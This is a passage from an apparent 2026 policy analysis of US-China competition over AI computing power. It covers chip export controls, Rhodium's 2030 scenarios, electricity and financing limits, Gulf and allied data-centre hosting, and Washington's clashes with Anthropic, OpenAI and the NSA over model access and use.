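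ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by mid-August (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the stockpile of about 600,000 chips in Hong Kong to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, and reports that Chinese companies still wanted the chips.

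Beijing seems to be limiting imports to what domestic chips cannot yet do. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the July decision was meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and that self-sufficiency remained the goal. A small number of H200s helps developers with training, where Ascend chips are weakest, and leaves most of the inference market to Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

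### The dispute over selling chips

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper, identifies Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a leading opponent of tighter export controls. Huang argues that tighter controls speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has made a similar case. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it expensive to switch. Nvidia can also spend its Chinese revenue on research. If Washington cuts these developers off, they have to buy from Huawei. Their money then pays for Huawei's next chips, and their complaints help Huawei fix its software. Eventually Huawei could compete with Nvidia around the world.

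The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that the controls have already encouraged an independent Chinese industry. The Asia Society finds that they have sped up domestic investment and workarounds. An analyst quoted by Tao in the Global Times expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips. The Global Times has an interest in making American controls look futile, but the analyst's reasoning is plausible, since companies that had planned to run their models on H200s would need an alternative.

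Supporters of controls reply that Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does. IFP argues that Huawei and its Chinese competitors cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing domestic ones. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. IFP also estimated that approving sales of the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip for China, would reduce the American lead in computing power to less than 4 to 1. If other American companies sold comparable chips, China could end up slightly ahead.

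Funding Nvidia's research is a weak reason to sell chips to China while suppliers are short of capacity. TSMC has warned that its capacity remains tight, according to CEPA, and memory is scarce everywhere. A chip made for China often uses components that could have gone into a chip for another customer, so the sale may bring Nvidia little additional revenue. The argument would be stronger if Nvidia had spare capacity or were selling older products that nobody else wanted.

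SemiAnalysis has proposed a compromise in which, according to The Decoder, Washington would approve the sale of a more powerful chip to China only once China could mass-produce an equivalent. American companies would then compete with Huawei for customers without giving China a capability it lacked. But this policy would slow Huawei less than earlier sales might, because Huawei would already have learned to make the chip.

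### Which evidence could settle it

The two sides disagree about how importing more American chips would affect Chinese chip production. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, importing H200s does not reduce its sales. Huawei appears to be in that position in 2026. Its output depends on memory, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that leading Chinese developers repeatedly cite a lack of computing power as a core constraint. Unsold Ascend chips, or factories cancelled after imports increased, would be evidence for Huang's view. Such effects are more likely towards 2030, when China should have much more memory and Huawei may have to compete harder for buyers.

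The H200 sales partly tested whether Washington can keep China dependent by offering it chips. Washington allowed the sales and Chinese companies wanted to buy, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. This supports the case for controls, because a supplier cannot make a country dependent if its government refuses the goods. But it is not decisive, because Beijing might have been less cautious if Washington had never restricted chips. The 2014 fund shows that China wanted its own industry before 2022, but not how hard it would have pushed without the controls.

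Huang's side has a better case on software. Every project that returns to Nvidia, as DeepSeek's R2 did, deprives Huawei of experience with demanding customers. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing companies that received many H200s with similar companies that did not. If the first group did much less work on software for Ascend chips, Nvidia's sales would be slowing Huawei even though its factories ran at full capacity.

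Smuggling and rentals make all this evidence harder to interpret. China's domestic chip industry grew while many of its potential customers were still using American hardware. Because China was never completely cut off from American chips, supporters of sales cannot attribute all of that growth to export controls, and supporters of controls have no example of a full cutoff to cite.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

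Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies. In its first scenario, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers, and the American lead peaks at 7:1 in 2027. In the second, Washington strictly enforces controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which raises the lead in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1.

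By 2030 the outcome also depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

| American lead in 2030 | Slow Chinese expansion | Fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the American total in 2030 is set at 100, China's total under managed access is 20 with slower domestic production and 33 with faster production. Under strict enforcement, the figures are 6 and 20, respectively. Faster production therefore adds 13 or 14 points under either policy, and managed access adds about as much at either speed of production. The American lead varies most under strict enforcement, from 5 to 1 if China's factories succeed to 17 to 1 if they don't, because China then has little besides its own chips.

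If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. If Huang is right, and enforcement causes the fast expansion while managed access keeps it slow, the American lead in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy, but the lead in 2027 is smaller under managed access. On these figures, even a strong version of the argument for sales does not give the United States a larger lead than enforcement would in either year.

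The two routes to 5 to 1 would leave China in different positions. With managed access, much of its computing power would be in data centres run by American companies, and Washington could cut it off. With strict enforcement and fast expansion, China would own most of its computing power and have an industry that could keep growing after 2030. A government that cared more about long-term leverage than about the size of its lead could therefore reasonably prefer managed access, if it believed that sales would slow Chinese production.

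Epoch AI's forecast is closer to the slow expansion. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, leaving very little time to build a stock one-fifth the size of America's by 2030. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is closer to the fast expansion, but only if Nvidia's output stops growing after 2028. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI forecasts one company's annual production, while Rhodium counts all the chips that Chinese companies can use.

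Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely waver between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep it from committing to either. It expects Beijing to continue pursuing self-reliance in the meantime.

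## Can electricity, money or third countries change the balance?

Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 are expressed in numbers of chips, but someone must also pay for the chips and supply them with electricity. China generates far more electricity than the United States and builds data centres faster, while American companies have far more money to spend. Other countries can provide either side with sites for data centres, capital or customers.

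### Who runs out of power first

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the whole American grid has today. Partly for this reason, Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world.

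Cheap and plentiful electricity can make up for inefficient chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents but 11.5 per cent in gigawatts. Each H100-equivalent in China therefore needs about two and a half times as much power as one elsewhere:

(11.5 ÷ 5) ÷ (88.5 ÷ 95) ≈ 2.5

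This ratio almost exactly cancels China's advantage in generation. If both countries devoted the same share of their electricity to AI, they would have about the same computing power. China is far from that point because it lacks the chips. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026, so China's share was about 3.5 gigawatts. Running non-stop for a year, China's AI data centres would use 0.3 per cent of the country's electricity.

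The United States is likely to reach the limit of its electricity supply much sooner than China. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide by 2031, with slightly less than 70 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. At full load, the American data centres would use about half as much electricity as the country generated in 2025, while those in China would use less than 5 per cent of Chinese generation. The forecast may be much too high, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of just over 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. But even if the United States had only 70 gigawatts, roughly the same share of that lower total, its data centres would use about 14 per cent of current American generation at full load.

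The more immediate American problem is connecting new supply and new customers to the grid. A new power source took five years on average to connect in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. Many developers avoid the queue by burning gas on site, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028.

Some of the delay comes from how grids are run. Texas lets power plants connect before all the grid upgrades are finished and reduces their output when the lines are full. Connection there takes two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if the centres could cut their demand on the grid 1 per cent of the time. The queues also contain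 many speculative projects. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power are dropped when developers have to pay.

Local opposition may be harder to overcome. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which used to welcome data centres, have proposed bills to block new ones, and Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest proposals will pass but expect opposition to grow.

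The American share of new computing power has so far kept rising despite these obstacles, though some of the chips may not yet have the electricity to run.

The shortage in China is of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months. They also find high vacancy rates, partly because the industry built many sites for small customers before AI developers started looking for large sites. They put the total capacity of data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. The IEA expects the gap to narrow in relative terms, with 67 gigawatts in China and 100 in the United States by 2030, according to Caixin (2026).

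These totals include data centres without AI chips, so they show how much room China has rather than how much AI it can run. If SMIC and CXMT greatly increased production, or Washington allowed large chip sales again, China could use that room to install chips quickly and accept their higher power consumption. Until then, OpenAI's warning that an "electron gap" threatens American leadership describes a risk to American growth more than a present Chinese advantage. OpenAI would also benefit if Washington responded by speeding up permits.

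### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes a country attractive for data centres. It estimates the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in ten countries, including the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Germany and India, but not China. The inputs are the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, maintenance and staff, along with taxes, expected revenue and the time it takes to start operating. The owner fills the site with Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. In simplified form, the value is:

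V = Σ CFₜ / 1.06ᵗ + 8E / 1.06¹²

CFₜ is the cash left in year t after costs, taxes and investment, and the sum covers 12 years. The last term represents the site's remaining value at the end, based on E, its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Dividing by 1.06 for each year reflects the 6 per cent return investors require after inflation.

For the American site, V is about $10 billion. The model gives these losses:

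| Change | Loss in value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 550 |
| Doubling of electricity prices | 441 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it | 172 |

Electricity costs less than 5 per cent of the site's revenue, so it matters less than many governments suppose. A company should therefore be willing to pay double the American price for electricity if that lets it open a year sooner.

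Discounting explains almost all the cost of delay. Delaying $10 billion by one year at a 6 per cent discount rate reduces its present value by $566 million, very close to the model's result. A frontier developer could lose much more, since its rivals might use the year to build better models and win its customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this danger, but a calculation for a single rented-out site cannot measure it.

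Demand matters more than speed. In the model, the site's owner rents out each chip for $10 an hour at first, and for less as newer chips appear. Customers take 70 per cent of the available hours, and each new generation of chips is about as profitable as the last. Raising revenue by 5 per cent increases the site's value by 8.5 per cent. If a fall has the same effect in reverse, revenue 3.2 per cent below expectations would reduce the site's value as much as a year's delay. If demand fell so far that the site lost money, opening late would reduce the loss.

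The model ranks the United States second, behind the UAE. It takes about 24 months from project approval to the first running chips in the United States, 22 in the UAE, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. An extra year would drop the United States to fifth. The estimates for most countries are based on a few projects, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only low to moderate confidence in those outside the United States.

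Faster construction does not by itself give China an advantage, because finishing a building early brings in revenue only if the owner has chips to put in it. Cheap Chinese land and labour also save relatively little, because computing equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of the capital cost. Halving all the other capital costs would reduce the total by only a tenth.

### How much each side can spend

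Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure this year, twice as much as in 2025. It puts American data-centre investment at about $800 billion. In 2025 the American figure was about ten times the Chinese one, according to a Rhodium estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. If the two estimates cover similar companies, China has been catching up in relative terms.

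The gap looks different in each measure of money:

| Measure | United States ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure investment, 2026 | about 800 | 139 | 6 to 1 |
| Annualised revenue of leading developers, September 2026 | 105 (two companies) | 11 (six companies) | 10 to 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 to 1 |

The last row comes from Stanford's AI Index, as cited in Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. It exaggerates the difference because it leaves out public money. State funds and related institutions provide about 25 per cent of direct investment in Chinese AI and 47 per cent of investment in chips and servers, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

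The revenue figures come from an October 2026 report by Epoch AI, and the journalist 张 gives the breakdown in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year and OpenAI $40 billion, while ByteDance, the largest Chinese earner, made about $4 billion and Alibaba $2.4 billion. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out much of what AI adds to the companies' advertising and cloud businesses.

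Chinese developers have many users but charge them little. Releasing model weights reduces their income further, because any cloud company can then run the model and undercut its developer. Within a day of Z.ai releasing GLM 5.3 Flash in August, 12 competitors were offering it. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models. Releasing weights helps Chinese models spread worldwide but leaves their developers less money for the next training run.

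Investors in both China and the United States are betting on demand that does not yet exist. Chinese laboratories' revenue covers less than 8 per cent of this year's investment. The American position is only somewhat better, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic equals about 13 per cent of American data-centre spending.

### If the money stops

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres largely out of their profits, but investment now absorbs almost all their spare cash. According to Rhodium Group, five American companies had free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of $191 billion in 2025 and $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Their net borrowing rose from $90 billion in all of 2025 to $163 billion in those six months.

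Rhodium Group considers the bond market and private credit central to whether the American AI boom can last. If lenders began to doubt that AI would earn enough to repay them, construction could stall even where chips and electricity were available.

Chinese companies are under similar financial pressure. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined negative free cash flow of 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies depend more on share sales and bank loans than on bonds. In September, ByteDance was finalising a three-year loan of $29.6 billion, which Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase were coordinating, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026). China's leading laboratories raised 179 billion yuan from investors in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times the total for 2025. Investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its yearly revenue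 and Anthropic at 21 times, so a fall in share prices could hurt Chinese laboratories badly.

A financial crisis would therefore slow both countries, but probably not equally. American investment could fall by half and still be almost three times China's present level. But Beijing could keep paying for chip factories while private American investors withdrew, and data centres would lose value as their chips aged. Rhodium expects Chinese state money to go mainly into chips rather than frontier laboratories. A long slump might help China's hardware industry catch up while its model developers struggled.

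There is some disagreement over whether money or chips holds China back more. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Yet Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, so low spending is partly a result of the chip shortage, and extra money would do little for Tencent while the shortage lasted. If Chinese factories or American licences ended it, finance would probably become the tighter limit.

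### Hosting, owning and making chips

A country with little AI of its own can take part in three ways, and each gives its government different powers.

| Role | What the government can do | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Host foreign-owned data centres | Tax and inspect them, set rules for data, or shut them down | New chips, models and the owner's cooperation |
| Own data centres, directly or through domestic companies | Decide who uses the computing power and for what | New chips and access to the best closed models |
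| Make chips or chipmaking machines | Withhold supplies that others need | Materials, designs and equipment from the rest of the chain |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting foreign companies' data centres is much better than buying AI services from abroad, because a company that has invested in a country has to listen to its government. Hosts can also require foreign companies to work with local partners. A Microsoft data centre in Kenya remains largely under Microsoft's control, though. Ownership gives more independence, particularly if the owner runs open-weight models, which it can use without anyone's permission. But the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so a country that uses them may depend on Chinese companies instead of American ones for the next version.

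### The Gulf and the Iran war

The Gulf states have gone furthest in offering to host computing capacity. In May 2025 the UAE agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were together aiming for eight to ten gigawatts by early 2026.

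At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and disrupted banking and payments. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region and threatened Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the Amazon infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American forces, and that Washington had not meaningfully consulted Gulf governments before the strikes on Iran. The Gulf states were hosting data centres whose use they did not control, and this gave Iran a reason to attack.

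The World Economic Forum (2026) describes the attacks as the first on data centres in war, but the Middle East Institute argues that Russia and Ukraine treated data centres as strategic targets from the start of their war. A government in a region exposed to such attacks may protect its sensitive data better by storing copies abroad than by keeping all of it at home.

The war's effect on data-centre building in the Gulf depends on how long investors expect the danger to last. The price of insurance against war damage there rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In the Carnegie model, a six-month delay with somewhat higher costs puts the UAE 1.7 per cent behind the United States, while a full year's delay with larger cost increases puts it 7.8 per cent behind and in sixth place. Nearly three months into the war, The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*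 reported that investment decisions were pausing. But the Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and the Middle East Institute expects the Gulf states to keep building because AI is central to their economic plans.

Even without the war, the Gulf was unlikely to tip the balance between Washington and Beijing. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) doubts that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres, since it has only about 2 per cent of world output. The Gulf may matter more as an investor than as a host. Its investments in AI reportedly total up to $300 billion, but Epoch AI considers them significant rather than critical, because the hyperscalers and the bond market pay for most data-centre construction.

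The war also raised gas prices by about 70 per cent in Europe and much of Asia, but hardly at all in the United States, which exports gas. This made other sites more expensive, which strengthened the reasons to build in America.

### Europe, South-East Asia and other national plans

The European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It plans to build up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. All five together would hold about as many chips as the UAE's agreement allows it to import in one year. By June 2026, more than a year after the announcement, construction had not begun on any of them.

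Europe 2031 forecasts that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, assuming most announced projects go ahead. Europe's global share would still be only slightly above 5 per cent, because other regions are growing too. The report recommends a target of 15 per cent, arguing that foreign governments and companies would then hesitate to cut off Europe's access to AI. But Europe already has stronger leverage through the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are harder to replace than a data centre.

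Announced gigawatt-scale projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 gigawatts, though many may never open. India is offering foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think faster approvals would achieve as much at lower public cost.

South-East Asian countries have attracted both Chinese and American business. In September 2026 Everlyn and colleagues forecast that the capacity Chinese hyperscalers lease abroad would double by 2029, to nearly four gigawatts. That would be about a sixth of China's current domestic data-centre capacity. Foreign sites can contain Nvidia chips that Chinese companies cannot legally import. The host governments control the land and the power supply, but they cannot keep this business if Washington uses its new licence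 rule to withhold the chips.

### A coalition or national systems

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that the United States and other democracies build AI infrastructure together through a loose network rather than a formal alliance. Members would approve each other's investments quickly, agree on common rules for testing AI, and jointly secure minerals and other supplies. They could also get preferential access to chips. Rhodium Group likewise argues that only a coalition can match China's manufacturing capacity and the size of its protected home market.

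The United States, its main allies and India together generate more electricity than China, so the coalition could in principle solve America's electricity problem. But the Carnegie model's own estimates suggest that moving projects abroad would usually slow them down, because only the UAE connects data centres faster than the United States. The proposal would help most if grid queues and opposition to data centres in the United States got worse while allies sped up their approvals.

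The effect of building data centres in allied countries also depends on whether chips or electricity are in shorter supply. Europe 2031 argues that the world's AI chip production is already close to its maximum, so a data centre in Europe uses chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. In its ambitious scenario, Europe gains about ten percentage points, mainly from the United States, which loses nine, while China loses only 1.5. Such a shift would make the coalition's computing power less vulnerable to a local disaster without adding much to the total. If American chips were sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity, however, allied sites would add usable capacity.

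Many allies worry more about depending on Washington. CNAS reported in 2025 that even close partners were calling for computing power from outside the United States. CNAS's own plan shows why, since it would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offer other partners "subfrontier" capacity. CNAS also recommended a partnership to draw Brazil closer, but the November 2026 rule put Brazil on the list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

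National systems offer limited protection against such decisions. A country that owns its data centres still needs foreign chips every few years, and few countries can afford to train a frontier model. But if a supplier cuts it off, the country can keep its hospitals, ministries and army running on models it already has. That requires far less computing power than competing at the frontier, so a country could build this reserve and still join the coalition.

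The harder problem is making American promises credible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest negotiating preferential access to chips with allies. The Biden administration instead imposed it through the Diffusion Rule, which Washington abandoned within four months. Allies therefore have good reason to want a supply guarantee that would survive a change of government.

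## Who commands this capacity, governments or companies?

The supply guarantee that allies want from Washington would have to bind companies as well, because companies own most American computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. This capacity adds to the US government's power only if the government can influence what owners and users do with it. It tried several ways of doing so in 2026 and was more successful at blocking companies' actions than at making them do what it wanted.

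### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped American developers of frontier models probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind used about a third of Google's computing power, and Meta's frontier laboratory used less than half of Meta's. Much of the rest went to cloud customers or to selecting the posts and advertisements people saw.

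The estimate depends on how many of the chips sold were already running. Epoch AI later published figures for the five developers totalling 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips start running three months after they are sold, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the five used 51 per cent.

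The leading developers are also adding computing power faster than everyone else. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the total and kept up that pace, they would have two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows how quickly a government could come to depend on two companies.

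*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) treats American companies' hardware and models as part of the structural power of the United States. The term comes from the political economist Susan Strange, who distinguished structural power, the deeper power to set the conditions under which others act, from the power to make another state do something. Ereli also notes that some observers call the present order "technopolar", meaning that a few technology companies have influence once held only by great powers. The ownership figures fit both descriptions, so conflicts between governments and companies are better evidence of who is in charge.

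### Export law and the withdrawal of two models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign person could use its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

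Commerce issued the order in an "is informed" letter, which it also uses with chip suppliers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls such letters fairly routine but the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal positions. Commerce treated a model itself as controlled technology, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's long-standing advice on cloud services. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

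The government was reportedly worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which had uncovered minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish its reasons.

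In July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told a House committee that Commerce had assessed the risks itself. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other department reviewed the decision, and that Kessler said the law did not require such a review. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. If the report is correct, Amazon helped to prompt the use of state power against Anthropic, a customer that gets much of its computing power from Amazon.

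On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Its letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Within days Commerce withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), ending an episode that had lasted less than three weeks.

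Washington had cut off users around the world, including those in allied countries, with a single letter. It could do so because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. A letter could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

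### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government communications, decide how capable of hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

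After what had happened to Anthropic, other developers had reason to doubt that they could refuse the government's requests. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration approved a general release 12 days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls it preapproval in practice. Kessler gave both papers some support when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

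The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Large companies had seen the rules, but most open-source developers had not (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the rules (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In November, a White House office declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

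Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officials ask for a delay or what they want in return. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. The government's own testers may not be able to fill this gap. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), officials told them to stop publishing reports on leading models, although CAISI continued to publish tests of Chinese ones.

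### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In June the government wanted fewer people to use Anthropic's models, but earlier in the year it had wanted to use them more freely itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in late 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in the second. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

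On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

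Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Their agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. That averages at most $100 million a year, about 1 per cent of the $9 billion Anthropic was earning annually at the start of 2026. The ban on defence contractors doing business with Anthropic was much more dangerous. Amazon and Google are both defence contractors, and they rent Anthropic large numbers of chips. Strict enforcement could have left Anthropic without most of its computing power.

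On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and violated the statute on supply-chain risks. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the ban and had told Anthropic "we are very close here", which gave little indication that it feared sabotage. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

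A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different statutes, as the government had argued, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The courts also assessed the danger differently. The California court looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models and found none. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk in itself, though every developer that updates its models has that ability.

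On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

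Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the government's threats, but the Pentagon still had access to AI. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. As long as several American companies make frontier models, the government can often get what it needs by changing supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in court, arguing that a government unhappy with a model can simply not buy it.

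### The NSA's request

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which might also interest an intelligence service. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

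The companies therefore accepted secrecy but did not publicly agree to stop. The NSA may have preferred a request to an order because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance. The agency has relied on cooperation before, as in the early 1980s, when many academic cryptographers agreed to send it their papers for voluntary review. But a request carries more weight after the government has shown that it can shut down a company's best models in an evening. It is unclear from the joint statement whether that influenced the laboratories.

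### How Beijing directs its companies

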